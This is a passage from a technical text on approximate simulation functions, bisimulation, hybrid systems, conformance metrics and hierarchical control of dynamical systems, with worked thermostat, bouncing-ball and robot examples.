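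works. It is at least the output gap. Write e = x₁ − x₂ for the gap, so that ė = −e + d. If |e| is above 0.1, the term −e pulls the gap towards zero more strongly than d can push it away, and V decreases. If |e| is at most 0.1, V has the constant value 0.1, and the gap cannot grow past 0.1 because the pull is at least as strong as the push there. (V has a kink at |e| = 0.1, which is why the argument treats the two sides separately.)

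If both systems start at the same state, V is 0.1, so ε = 0.1. No smaller bound holds, because under the constant disturbance d = 0.1 the gap is 0.1(1 − e^(−t)), which approaches 0.1. If the real system may start anywhere in [0, 1] and the model anywhere in [0, 0.8], the worst case is the real system starting at 1. The closest starting point for the model is then 0.8, so ε = 0.2. Girard and Pappas work a similar example with a disturbance between 0 and 1 and obtain V = max(|x₁ − x₂|, 1), which gives the distance of 1 that the previous section found by comparing trajectories.

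Reversing the sign of the dynamics gives the real system ẋ₁ = x₁ + d and the model ẋ₂ = x₂. Both start at the same state, and the gap obeys ė = e + d. The table shows how the constant disturbance d = 0.1 affects the gap in both cases and in a third case between them.

| Real system | Model | Gap at time t | Gap at t = 5 | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẋ₁ = −x₁ + d | ẋ₂ = −x₂ | 0.1(1 − e^(−t)) | 0.099 | approaches 0.1 |
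| ẋ₁ = d | ẋ₂ = 0 | 0.1t | 0.5 | grows without limit |
| ẋ₁ = x₁ + d | ẋ₂ = x₂ | 0.1(e^t − 1) | 14.7 | grows without limit |

A small local prediction error does not bound how far a model and a system drift apart. In all three rows, the model's predicted rate of change at any given state differs from the true one by at most 0.1, but after five time units the gap in the last row is almost 150 times the gap in the first. In the last two rows, no simulation function has a finite value at equal starting states, because V would have to be at least as large as a gap that has no upper limit.

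A textbook estimate turns a local error δ into the bound (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1) on the gap between trajectories. L is a Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a difference in velocities to the corresponding difference in states. Both ẋ = −x and ẋ = x have L = 1, so with δ = 0.1 the estimate at t = 5 is 14.7 for both. This is exact for the unstable system but about 150 times too large for the stable one, because L measures how fast velocities change with the state, not whether they bring trajectories together or drive them apart. The estimate can still be useful over a short horizon, since at t = 1 it is only 0.17.

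Local bounds are easy to confuse with simulation functions because they have similar names. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a neural network to bound the difference between the next-state predictions of a mathematical model and of a simulator, at each state and input. The bound includes a margin based on Lipschitz constants to cover points outside the training data. Such a "simulation gap function" could equal 0.1 everywhere in both the stable and the unstable example. Deriving a simulation function from it would also require knowing whether the dynamics shrink existing errors.

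That second ingredient is usually some form of incremental stability, meaning that any two trajectories under the same input converge. Tabuada, Ames and colleagues (2007), in *Approximate Reduction of Dynamical Systems*, use notions of this kind to state when one can project a system onto fewer dimensions with a guaranteed error bound. In discrete time, suppose each step takes V to at most κV + c, where κ < 1 is the factor by which old errors shrink and c is the new error per step. Then V never exceeds the larger of its starting value and c/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, c/(1 − κ) is 0.1, ten times the error added in a single step, and it grows without bound as κ approaches 1. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines a simulation function with such a contraction factor and an interface that chooses the concrete system's input.

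### Computing V for linear systems

In the scalar examples one can guess V. For larger linear systems, Girard and Pappas fix the general shape of V and let a computer find the coefficients. Stack the two state vectors into one long vector x = (x₁, x₂). Let A be the matrix with A₁ and A₂ as diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, so that ẋ = Ax when there are no disturbances, and let C = [C₁ −C₂], so that Cx is the difference between the outputs. For systems without disturbances they look for a function V(x) = √(xᵀMx), where M is a symmetric matrix such that

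M ≥ CᵀC,  AᵀM + MA ≤ 0.

For matrices, P ≥ Q means that zᵀPz ≥ zᵀQz for every vector z. The first inequality makes xᵀMx at least ‖Cx‖², the squared output gap. The second makes the rate of change of xᵀMx, which is xᵀ(AᵀM + MA)x, at most zero. These two matrix inequalities replace a condition on infinitely many pairs of states. They are called linear matrix inequalities because they are linear in the unknown entries of M, and standard semidefinite programming methods solve them efficiently.

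With disturbances this shape is too restrictive. √(xᵀMx) is zero when both states are zero, so it could be a bisimulation function only if the two systems produced identical outputs whenever they both start at zero. Girard and Pappas therefore add a constant, as in the scalar example:

V(x) = max(√(xᵀMx), α).

They keep M ≥ CᵀC and replace the second inequality by a stricter one, for some λ > 0:

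AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0.

Without disturbances, r = √(xᵀMx) now shrinks at a rate of at least λr. The constant α has to be large enough to absorb the disturbances:

α ≥ (1/λ) · max over x with xᵀMx = 1 of max over u₁ of min over u₂ of xᵀM(B₁u₁, B₂u₂),

where (B₁u₁, B₂u₂) is the stacked vector of the two disturbance terms. This condition means that, once u₂ has answered u₁, the disturbances can raise r at a rate of at most λα. The total rate of change of r is then at most λα − λr, which is negative whenever r exceeds α. In the scalar example, xᵀMx is (x₁ − x₂)², λ is 1 and α is 0.1. For a bisimulation function, α must also satisfy the same condition with the roles of u₁ and u₂ exchanged.

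The quadratic part of V describes the error during the start-up phase and depends on the initial states, while α describes the long-run error and does not depend on them. If the second system's disturbances can cancel the effect of the first system's disturbances on the gap, α can be zero, and the two systems then behave identically in the long run.

Girard and Pappas prove that a bisimulation function of this form exists for any two asymptotically stable linear systems (those whose undisturbed trajectories all decay to zero) with bounded disturbances. If the initial sets are also bounded, the two systems are approximately bisimilar with some finite precision ε. This holds even for unrelated systems, because all their outputs stay within a bounded region, so the existence of a finite ε is no evidence that one system is a good model of the other. To judge that, an engineer has to compare the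 size of ε with the error margin the application can tolerate.

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Constrained Linear Systems* (Girard, 2007) describes MATISSE, a Matlab toolbox that implements the method. It evaluates how precisely a projection of a constrained linear system approximates the original.

### Unstable directions

The theorem does not extend to unstable systems, for the reason shown in the scalar example. For these systems, Girard and Pappas split each system's state into an unstable part, which grows on its own, and a stable part, which decays. They require an exact bisimulation between the unstable parts and allow error only in the stable parts. V is infinite for any pair of states whose unstable parts do not match exactly, and has the same form as before for all other pairs.

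In this construction, u₂ must have an effect on the unstable part of the second system equivalent to that of u₁ on the unstable part of the first. Only the remaining freedom in choosing u₂ can be used to reduce the error in the stable part. For example, give the unstable model above its own disturbance, ẋ₂ = x₂ + d₂. If the bound is |d₂| ≤ 0.1, d₂ can equal d and the model can match the real system exactly. If the bound is only 0.09, d₂ falls short by 0.01 when d = 0.1, and the gap between the model and the real system grows to 1.5 by t = 5.

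The simplest way to get an exact match is to keep the unstable part unchanged and simplify only the rest. An unstable direction can be dropped if it never affects the output, but models of physical systems seldom have many such directions, so the number of unstable directions is usually a lower limit on the size of the abstract system.

Girard and Pappas tried this on a system with ten state variables, ten disturbances, two outputs and a four-dimensional unstable part. A model of the unstable part alone was too coarse to establish safety, although the original system was safe. They then added the two stable directions that decay most slowly, and the resulting six-variable model was accurate enough.

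The 100-variable experiment from the previous section followed the same pattern. The original system had no disturbances, so a quadratic V sufficed, and Girard and Pappas computed it by solving a single system of linear equations for M, called a Lyapunov equation. For the ten-variable model, they added the four stable directions with the slowest decay. The inconclusive analysis of the six-variable model took less than 1 second, so an engineer who tried it first would still have finished in about a tenth of the time the full system required. However, the stable dynamics were random, so the test is better evidence of the method's speed than of how far one can compress the models engineers use.

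### Polynomial systems and sums of squares

For nonlinear systems, a quadratic V often does not exist, and checking whether a general polynomial is non-negative everywhere is computationally hard. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, replace that question with an easier one. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it can take the form q₁² + q₂² + … + q_m² for some polynomials q₁ to q_m. Any such polynomial is non-negative, and semidefinite programming can search for the squares. For systems without disturbances whose equations and outputs are polynomials, they set V = √p and look for a polynomial p such that two expressions are sums of squares:

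p(x) − ‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖²,  −∇p(x) · f(x),

where f(x) is the vector of both systems' velocities. The first expression ensures that V is at least the output gap, and the second that V does not increase.

The engineer has to choose in advance which terms p may contain, because the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A general polynomial of degree four has 210 coefficients in 6 variables and about 6.7 million in 110. The program then chooses the coefficients to minimise their weighted sum, using weights the engineer also picks.

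Girard and Pappas show how much depends on these choices. Their real system is nonlinear, with three state variables and outputs y₁ = 0.1x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₃. It starts with x₁ between −2 and 2, x₂ = 0 and x₃ between 4 and 6. Their first model is the linear system that approximates it near the origin, with states x̃₁, x̃₂ and x̃₃ and the same initial set. In the first attempt, p contained only the squares of the six variables. The program found a solution, so V is a bisimulation function. But p has no terms that compare x₁ with x̃₁ or x₃ with x̃₃, so V is large even when both systems are in the same state. With the published coefficients, the initial sets give ε ≈ 10.4, although the outputs start only about 4 to 6 units from the origin.

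In the second attempt, they built p from differences such as (x₁ − x̃₁)² and (x₂ − x̃₂)(x₃ − x̃₃), together with terms containing x₁. They chose the terms so that p would vanish on the pairs of states where the two systems match exactly. The program had no solution with quadratic terms alone, but adding x₁⁴ gave one with ε = 0.679.

The coefficients showed that errors in x₁ mattered far less than errors in x₂ and x₃, so Girard and Pappas dropped x̃₁ from the model. For the two-variable linear model that remained, a polynomial with only four terms gave ε = 0.590. The reachable set of this model stayed more than 0.590 away from the unsafe set, which proved the nonlinear system safe.

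If the three-variable model starts with x̃₁ = 0, then x̃₁ stays at 0 and the model reproduces every trajectory of the two-variable one. By the triangle inequality, the three-variable model must therefore also simulate the nonlinear system with the smaller model's precision of 0.590. Its bound of 0.679 is looser than necessary for the one direction that the safety proof needs. The bound may be larger because matching in both directions is harder, or simply because the terms were poorly chosen.

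Later work uses the same kind of program to compute a controller, and sometimes the reduced model, along with V. Smith, Yin and Arcak (2019), in *Continuous Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, compute a simulation function together with the interface, the controller that makes the detailed system follow the simple one. For linear systems with unknown equations, Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control*, obtain the reduced model, the simulation function and the interface from one semidefinite program, using noisy measurements of a single trajectory. Johansson and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data*, apply a similar approach to nonlinear systems, including a circuit with 20 state variables.

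### Failed searches and loose bounds

Finding a simulation function is enough to show that two systems are close, but failing to find one does not show that they are far apart. If the program finds no solution, the systems may be far apart, or the engineer may have chosen the wrong terms, as happened before Girard and Pappas added x₁⁴. A sum-of-squares program can also miss a valid function, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. Showing that two systems are far apart requires other evidence, such as a trajectory of the first system that the second demonstrably cannot follow.

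A successful search can also produce a bound that is too large to use. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) write in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* that MATISSE handles both stable and unstable systems with an amount of computation that grows only polynomially with system size, but that its error bound may be very conservative when some of the matrices are ill-conditioned (small changes in their entries cause large changes in the result). The model may then be useless for verification even if it is accurate.

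Tran and colleagues' own method starts from balanced truncation, a standard technique that discards the state directions that inputs barely affect and that barely affect the outputs. It bounds the error due to the initial state and the error due to the input separately, then adds the two bounds. It also gives each output its own tolerance instead of a single ε for all of them, which helps when one output is much closer to its limit than the others. They report reducing systems with about a thousand variables to tens, with errors small enough to settle the safety questions they posed.

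Simulation can give even tighter bounds. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier method by Zhi Han and Bruce Krogh that runs the full and reduced models from every corner of the initial set and measures the error directly. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so a system with 20 uncertain initial values needs about a million simulations, and one with 100 needs about 10³⁰.

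## Systems with modes and jumps

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a gearbox shifting, a heater switching on, or a ball reversing its velocity when it hits the floor. In the previous sections, every differential equation kept the same form while the system ran. Approximate simulation needs extra conditions for hybrid systems, because an error in the continuous part can change when a jump occurs, and jumps can make the error larger or smaller.

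### Modes, flows, guards and resets

A hybrid system has a finite set of modes and a set of permitted transitions between them. Girard and colleagues specify the rest as follows:

- each mode has a differential equation, possibly with a disturbance, which governs the flow (the continuous motion) in that mode;
- each mode has an invariant, the set of continuous states in which the system may remain in that mode;
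- each transition has a guard, the set of continuous states from which the system may jump;
- each transition has a reset, which gives the possible continuous states just after the jump;
- the system has a set of initial states, each consisting of a mode and a continuous state.

A thermostat can be modeled with two modes, where x is the room temperature in °C and time is in minutes. When the heater is off, ẋ = −0.1x + d, where d is a disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01. When it is on, ẋ = −0.1(x − 30) + d. The invariant of the "off" mode is x ≥ 18 and the guard for switching on is x = 18, so the heater switches on at exactly 18°. The invariant of the "on" mode is x ≤ 22, and the heater switches off at 22°. The resets leave x unchanged because switching the heater does not change the temperature at that instant. A bouncing ball has only one mode, but its reset changes the state by reversing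 the velocity.

To turn a hybrid system into a transition system, Girard and colleagues label each flow with its duration and give every jump the same special label, because jumps take no time. The output consists of the mode and a continuous part, such as the temperature. The distance between two outputs is the distance between their continuous parts if they are in the same mode, and infinite otherwise.

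### One error level for each mode

Let H₁ be the detailed hybrid system and H₂ the simple one, with the same modes and the same transitions. For each mode l, take a simulation function V_l for the two differential equations in that mode and a number β_l, the error level allowed there. Girard and colleagues prove that H₂ approximately simulates H₁ if four conditions hold:

1. **Invariants.** If x₁ is in H₁'s invariant for mode l and V_l(x₁, x₂) ≤ β_l, then x₂ is in H₂'s invariant.
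2. **Guards.** If x₁ is in H₁'s guard for a transition out of l and V_l(x₁, x₂) ≤ β_l, then x₂ is in H₂'s guard for the same transition.
3. **Resets.** If the systems jump from l to l′ from such a pair, then for every state x₁′ that H₁ may enter, H₂ may enter some x₂′ with V_l′(x₁′, x₂′) ≤ β_l′.
4. **Initial states.** For every initial state x₁ of H₁ in mode l, H₂ has an initial state x₂ in the same mode with V_l(x₁, x₂) ≤ β_l.

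The precision ε is the largest of the β_l. The relation contains every pair of states that have the same mode l and satisfy V_l(x₁, x₂) ≤ β_l. When H₁ flows, H₂ can flow for the same time without increasing V_l, and the first condition lets H₂ remain in mode l. When H₁ jumps, the second condition lets H₂ jump too, and the third condition keeps the new pair in the relation.

For the thermostat, let H₂ be a model without the disturbance. The gap e = x₁ − x₂ obeys ė = −0.1e + d in both modes, so V = max(|x₁ − x₂|, 0.1) is a simulation function in both, by the same argument as for the stable example in the previous section. If the two systems start in the same mode at the same temperature, β = 0.1 is enough for each mode. However, H₂ needs different switching points from the original, because it must switch at the same moment as the real room to stay in the same mode. When the room reaches 18°,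 the model may still be at 18.1°, so H₂ must be able to switch on anywhere between 17.9° and 18.1°, and off anywhere between 21.9° and 22.1°.

The wider guards make the model nondeterministic and loosen the bound on the real temperature. The model's temperature can now range from 17.9° to 22.1°, so adding ε on each side gives a bound of 17.8° to 22.2°, although the real system's invariants keep its temperature between 18° and 22°.

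### Resets that enlarge the error

A reset acts on both states and can increase the distance between them. Suppose a jump from mode 1 to mode 2 doubles x, a jump back leaves x unchanged, and V = |x₁ − x₂| in both modes. The first jump requires β₂ ≥ 2β₁ and the second requires β₁ ≥ β₂, but no positive β₁ and β₂ satisfy both. If the flows do not reduce the error, ten cycles multiply it by 1,024.

The theorem can also fail to give a bound on a cycle where the error is bounded. Let ẋ = −x in both modes, and suppose that the system always spends at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 time units in mode 1. The gap then at least halves before each doubling. But the third condition covers every pair with V ≤ β₁ at the guard, regardless of how long the systems have been flowing. We can fix this by adding to the state a clock c that resets to zero at each jump and using V = e^c |x₁ − x₂| in mode 1. This V stays constant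 during the flow. At the guard, c is at least ln 2, so V ≤ β means that the gap is at most β/2 before the doubling and at most β after it.

Girard and colleagues identify three classes of systems for which they can compute the error levels.

If the transitions form no cycles, the engineer can number the modes so that every jump leads to a higher-numbered mode. The initial states determine β₁, and each later level depends on the earlier levels and any initial states in its own mode. If the initial error is 0.1 and two successive jumps each double it, the levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so ε = 0.4.

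A reset is memoryless if the possible states after a jump do not depend on the state before it. For example, a machine might always refill a tank to between 9.9 and 10.1 litres, however much was left. The refill erases the earlier error, so the engineer can calculate the error level for each mode separately, even when the modes form a cycle.

When resets are contracting, whatever state H₁ enters after a jump, H₂ can enter one for which V is no larger than it was before the jump. A single β, equal to the worst initial mismatch, then works for every mode. The thermostat has contracting resets because they leave the continuous state unchanged and both modes share the same V.

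### A robot that stays in a ring

Girard and colleagues test the theorem on a robot that moves in a plane. Its motors set its acceleration. A low-level controller makes the robot follow a reference point w, which moves at velocity v. A high-level controller chooses v from six velocities, one for each mode, all with speed 0.2. The detailed system has six continuous variables, two each for the robot's position y₁, its velocity ẏ₁ and the reference point w. The simple system has only a position y₂, whose velocity is exactly v.

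The same simulation function works in all six modes:

V = max(√(‖y₁ − w‖² + 100‖y₁ − w + 2ẏ₁‖²), 0.4) + ‖w − y₂‖.

The first term bounds the distance from the robot to the reference point, and the second is the distance from the reference point to the simple model. Because w and y₂ move at the same velocity, the second term stays at zero if they start together. The robot starts at rest on the reference point, so the square root is zero and V = 0.4. Jumps change only the mode, so the resets are contracting. This gives β = 0.4 in every mode and ε = 0.4.

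The robot may start anywhere on a segment between 4 and 6 units from the origin. When Girard and colleagues tried to compute the reachable set of the detailed system, the algorithm did not terminate. They stopped it after a fixed number of iterations, so the resulting set does not cover where the robot can go later. For the simple system, with its guards and invariants widened as the theorem requires, they computed the reachable set exactly. Every position the robot can reach lies within 0.4 of this set, which proves that the robot stays forever in an annulus, a ring around the origin. Simplification saved computing time in the linear examples of the previous sections, but here it allowed the calculation to finish.

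### When two systems are in different modes

The theorem applies to approximations that simplify the flows but keep the modes and transitions unchanged. Girard and colleagues left the approximation of the discrete part to later work. The theorem does not apply if an engineer merges two gears of a gearbox model into one, however similar the gears are.

Even two trajectories of the same system can be close in every continuous variable and still pass through different modes. In *Metrization and Simulation of Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Burden, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) describe a system with two variables, each of which triggers a mode change when it crosses zero. The system passes through one intermediate mode if the first variable crosses slightly earlier, and through another if the second does. A trajectory on which both cross at once therefore has nearby trajectories that pass through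 each of these modes. Burden and colleagues point out that, as a result, a metric that always keeps modes at least one unit apart cannot be used to prove that a simulation approximates this trajectory.

Burden and colleagues propose to measure distance along the shortest path between two states, where the path may jump from a guard to the corresponding reset state without adding to its length. Suppose two thermostats are at 18.05°, one with its heater off and the other with it on. The path goes down 0.05° to the guard at 18°, crosses into the other mode and goes back up 0.05°, so the distance is 0.1 rather than infinity. With this metric, they prove that their simulation algorithm converges to the true trajectory at a known rate if the trajectory meets a stability condition. They require the two modes to be connected by resets and the guards to lie on the boundaries of the regions in which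 the modes operate.

### Jumps at slightly different times

Suppose two perfectly elastic balls fall from rest at the same moment, one from 5.1 metres and the other from 5.2 metres. Both hit the floor at about 10 m/s, 0.01 seconds apart. Between the two impacts, one ball is moving up and the other down, so their velocities differ by about 20 m/s.

Starting the balls closer together does not reduce the velocity difference. If they fall from 5.1 and 5.101 metres, the difference lasts only 0.0001 seconds but is still about 20 m/s. Biemond, Heemels and colleagues (2015), in *Distance function design and Lyapunov techniques for the stability of hybrid trajectories*, call this the "peaking phenomenon" and trace it to using the ordinary straight-line distance. In an approximate simulation relation, ε must bound the gap at every moment, so it must be about 20 if the output includes velocity. If the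 output is only the height, the balls are at most about 0.1 metres apart between the two impacts.

The theorem of Girard and colleagues avoids the peak by widening the model's guards. A model ball that may bounce at any height up to 0.1 metres can bounce at the same moment as the real one. This works only if the engineer can design the model, so it doesn't help when comparing two existing systems, such as a simulation and the machine built from it.

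Researchers who design controllers to follow a reference trajectory face the same difficulty. *Sensitivity analysis of hybrid systems with state jumps* (2014) describes two earlier remedies. One ignores very short intervals around the jumps. The other, for elastic impacts, measures the distance to the reference trajectory or to its mirror image, whichever is nearer. Halfway between the two impacts, both balls are about 0.05 metres above the floor. Reflecting the second ball through the floor changes its position to −0.05 metres and its velocity to about +10 m/s, so it differs from the first ball by only 0.1 metres and 0.1 m/s.

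Biemond and colleagues give a systematic way to design such distance functions for systems whose state triggers the jumps. *On the graphical stability of hybrid solutions with non-matching jump times* (Biemond, 2019) gives conditions under which stability in such a distance keeps the graphs of neighbouring trajectories close, even when their jump times differ slightly.

### Tolerances for time and output

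Conformance, a measure of how similarly two systems behave when they receive the same input, is also based on comparing graphs. In *Results on solution sets to hybrid systems with applications to stability theory*, Goebel and Teel index each point of a trajectory by the elapsed time t and the number of jumps so far, j. They prove that, over a bounded time and number of jumps, every trajectory of a slightly perturbed system is close to some trajectory of the original.

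Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt this to engineering models by setting separate tolerances for time and output. Two trajectories are (τ,ε)-close, up to a time T and a number of jumps J, if every point (t, j) of each one has a partner (s, j) on the other such that

|t − s| < τ and the outputs differ by less than ε.

The partner must come after the same number of jumps, so a ball that has bounced once is never compared with one that has not bounced. With height in metres and velocity in metres per second, the two balls are (0.011, 0.15)-close for the first two seconds, instead of 20 apart.

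If the jumps are not observable, Abbas and colleagues drop the jump count j and compare only times and outputs, which lets them test a physical device or a purchased component whose equations they do not know. They use an optimisation program to search for an initial state and an input that violate the chosen tolerances. They can also shrink one tolerance while holding the other fixed, so the designer can see how much tightening the time tolerance reduces output accuracy.

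Abbas and colleagues used the same search to compare a navigation system with 16 modes to 15 altered versions of it. They allowed a version to be in a different mode from the original if the two returned to the same mode within 0.5 seconds. The search found violations in 12 versions. The other three had altered "horizontal" guards, and 20 runs of 500 tests each found no violation in them. In each of the three versions with altered "vertical" guards, the first test of every run found a violation. A designer can therefore place the horizontal guards less precisely than the vertical ones.

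A test gives only a lower bound on the distance, the largest found among the inputs tried, whereas a simulation function gives an upper bound for all permitted inputs. Abbas and colleagues note that their optimisation method would find any violation with probability approaching 1 as the search continues, but this result does not apply to a search that stops after 500 tests.

### What closeness preserves of a timed specification

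A timed specification sets time limits, as in "the temperature reaches 21° within 3 minutes". Engineers often write such specifications in Metric Temporal Logic, which attaches time intervals to words like "eventually" and "always". An ordinary approximate simulation, with durations as labels, leaves the time limits unchanged and shifts only the temperature thresholds, by ε. If two trajectories are merely (τ,ε)-close, the time limits shift as well:

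| The model satisfies | A (τ,ε)-close trajectory satisfies |
|---|---|
| reaches 21° within 3 minutes of the start | reaches 21° − ε within 3 + τ minutes of the start |
| stays below 25° from minute 10 to minute 20 | stays below 25° + ε from minute 10 + τ to minute 20 − τ |

In the second row the interval shrinks, because a point near either end may have its partner outside the original interval. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, give general rules for rewriting a formula that holds for a model into one that holds for a system derived from it. *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance* (2020) uses Metric Temporal Logic to characterise the conformance relation itself.

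Specifications about the order of events are harder to preserve. Suppose one system emits a brief pulse of height 1 and, 0.005 seconds later, a pulse of height 2, while another emits the same pulses in reverse order. If τ is 0.01 and j is not observable, the two outputs are (τ,ε)-close for every positive ε, because each value in one output also occurs in the other less than 0.01 seconds away. But the specification "a pulse of height 1 occurs and a pulse of height 2 follows" holds only for the first system. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) expresses this kind of closeness as a logical formula about pairs of trajectories. The formula requires only that a similar value occur somewhere within τ, so it does not restrict the order of the values.

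### Stretching time without changing the order

Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, preserve the order by comparing trajectories after stretching and compressing the time axis. A retiming r is a continuous, strictly increasing map from the time interval of one trajectory onto that of the other. The Skorokhod distance between trajectories x and y is

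inf over r of max( sup over t of |r(t) − t|, sup over t of d(x(r(t)), y(t)) ).

The first quantity is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest output gap that remains after the shift. Retiming can line up the two balls' impacts and remove the 20 m/s peak, but it cannot exchange the pulses in the two pulse sequences, so an output gap of 1 remains there.

Because one number measures errors in both time and output, the engineer must first choose units for each. In a test of an aircraft pitch controller, Deshmukh and colleagues made one unit of distance equal to 0.5 seconds or 0.08 radians, the largest errors they would accept.

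If one trajectory satisfies a timed formula, any trajectory at Skorokhod distance less than ε from it satisfies a relaxed version of the formula. The relaxed version keeps the order of events. A time limit [a, b] between two events becomes [a − 2ε, b + 2ε], because the two events may shift by ε in opposite directions. Thresholds on the outputs loosen by the largest change that an error of ε in each variable can cause in the quantity they bound. The result also covers limits that link several events, such as a bound on the sum of the squares of three delays.

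Suppose the first room's thermostat meets the specification "whenever the temperature falls to 18°, it reaches 21° within 3 minutes", and 1° and 1 minute each count as one unit. If the second room is at a Skorokhod distance below 0.1, its guarantee is "whenever the temperature falls to 17.9°, it reaches 20.9° within 3.2 minutes". The trigger temperature is lowered along with the target because the second room might reach 18° when the first has only fallen to 18.05°, which is too warm to trigger the original specification.

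In the aircraft test, Deshmukh and colleagues compared a continuous controller with a digital one that reads its sensors at fixed intervals. With readings every 0.1 seconds, the largest distance they found was 0.11, which corresponds to 0.055 seconds or about 0.009 radians. A time limit of 2.5 seconds would therefore become 2.61 seconds. With readings every 0.5 seconds, the distance was 1.51, which exceeds the errors they had chosen to accept. They also compared two versions of an engine model that differed only in their numerical integration method. After 296 simulations, they found an input that put the outputs 1.04 apart, just over the limit of 1.0.

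The reported distances come from searches over inputs, so the figure of 2.61 seconds is guaranteed only for the inputs tested. Deshmukh and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider simulation and bisimulation functions extremely difficult to find for complex industrial models.

*Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) connects the two approaches by using certificates much like simulation functions to establish conformance. These certificates come from the relation with two tolerances that Julius and colleagues introduced. But the timing errors this relation permits can add up from one move to the next.

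### Timing errors that grow with time

The ball that falls from 5.2 metres takes slightly longer over each bounce than the other ball. The time between their corresponding impacts therefore grows, from 0.01 seconds at the first impact to 0.03 at the second, 0.05 at the third and 0.99 at the fiftieth, and it eventually exceeds any fixed τ.

D'Innocenzo, Julius and colleagues meet the same problem in *Approximate timed abstractions of hybrid automata* when they replace a hybrid system with a timed automaton, a finite model whose only continuous variables are clocks. Existing tools can check timed specifications on such models automatically. The timed automaton must visit exactly the same modes as the original system, and only the switching times may differ.

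In the counterexample, the hybrid system repeats a loop whose duration is the same in every round. The initial state determines this duration, which can be anything from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 seconds. A timed automaton has only finitely many modes, so it cannot store an arbitrary duration exactly. Even a tiny error in each round accumulates until the total timing error exceeds any finite bound.

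They therefore measure timing errors in proportion to the time elapsed:

d(t₁, t₂) = |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂).

This measure compares times by their ratio, so 1 second is as far from 2 seconds as 100 seconds is from 200. The nth impacts of the two balls are about 0.005 apart for every n. Unlike absolute errors, relative errors do not accumulate, because if each duration in one system is within 4% of its counterpart in the other, the total duration is also within 4% of the other system's total.

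The algorithm of D'Innocenzo and colleagues groups the states in which the system can enter a mode so that all states in a group take nearly the same time to reach the next guard. It gives each group a single duration. For the loop, they use nine groups and report a relative precision of 0.02, although the group boundaries they print give about 0.027 for the first group. The algorithm may run forever if the modes form a cycle and no disturbance acts on the flow. Otherwise, it always finishes.

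They also cite a result for TCTL, a logic for timed specifications that can refer to several possible futures. If two systems are approximately bisimilar in their timing and one satisfies a TCTL formula, the other satisfies a formula with slightly different time limits. With a relative precision of 0.02, matching times can differ by a factor of up to 1.02/0.98 ≈ 1.04, so a deadline of 100 seconds in the timed automaton becomes about 104 seconds in the original system.

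## Steering the detailed system with a plan made for the simple one

Engineers use simple models to control detailed systems as well as to verify them. They plan a motion for the simple model and make the detailed system follow it to within ε. The definition of approximate simulation stays the same, but the detailed system must now simulate the simple model, which is the reverse of verification.

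### Which system has to follow

Let T₁ be the concrete system and T₂ the abstract one. Verification requires T₁ ⪯_ε T₂, because the abstract system must be able to follow every trajectory of the concrete one. Control requires the reverse, T₂ ⪯_ε T₁, because the planner picks a trajectory of the abstract system and the concrete system has to produce a trajectory close to it.

A model that works for verification may not work for planning. The thermostat model in the previous section can switch its heater on anywhere between 17.9° and 18.1°. In verification, this extra freedom only loosens the bound. But a plan could rely on keeping the heater off until 17.9°, which is impossible in a real room, where the heater switches on at 18°.

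A model that lacks some of the robot's abilities, such as one that can move in only six directions, may be useless for verification because it cannot represent everything the robot might do. But the robot may easily follow any plan made for it. In the extreme case of a model that never moves, every robot that can stand still follows it with ε = 0, but a plan for this model can only keep the robot still. Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, guard against such models by also requiring an exact simulation in the verification direction. The model then shares useful properties of the concrete system, such as controllability, the ability to reach any state with a suitable input.

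The abstract and concrete inputs are both hypothetical in verification, but in control the abstract input is the planner's command and the concrete input is a real signal to a motor. The controller has to compute that signal in real time, without knowing the planner's later commands.

### The interface

Let the concrete system be ẋ₁ = f₁(x₁, u₁) and the abstract system ẋ₂ = f₂(x₂, u₂), with outputs y₁ and y₂. An interface is a function k that gives the concrete input:

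u₁ = k(u₂, x₁, x₂).

The controller simulates the abstract system while the machine runs. At each instant it computes the machine's input u₁ from the planner's command u₂, the simulated state x₂ and the machine's measured state x₁.

A simulation function V with interface k must be at least the output gap, as before, and must satisfy, for every permitted command u₂,

∇₁V · f₁(x₁, k(u₂, x₁, x₂)) + ∇₂V · f₂(x₂, u₂) ≤ 0.

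The earlier definition required only that some suitable input exist for the system that follows. Here k specifies which one.

In 2009, Girard and Pappas introduced a version that is easier to satisfy, which Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020), in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, restate. V has to decrease only when it is large compared with the command. More precisely, there is a continuous, increasing function γ with γ(0) = 0 such that the left-hand side above is negative whenever V(x₁, x₂) > γ(‖u₂‖). The output gap then never exceeds

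ε = max{ V(x₁(0), x₂(0)), γ(max ‖u₂‖) },

where max ‖u₂‖ is the size of the largest command in the plan.

To prove this, suppose V rises above ε at some time. Before that time there is a last moment at which V equals ε, and between the two times V is greater than ε, which is at least γ(‖u₂‖). But V decreases whenever it is greater than γ(‖u₂‖), so it cannot have risen above ε. V therefore stays at or below ε, and so does the output gap.

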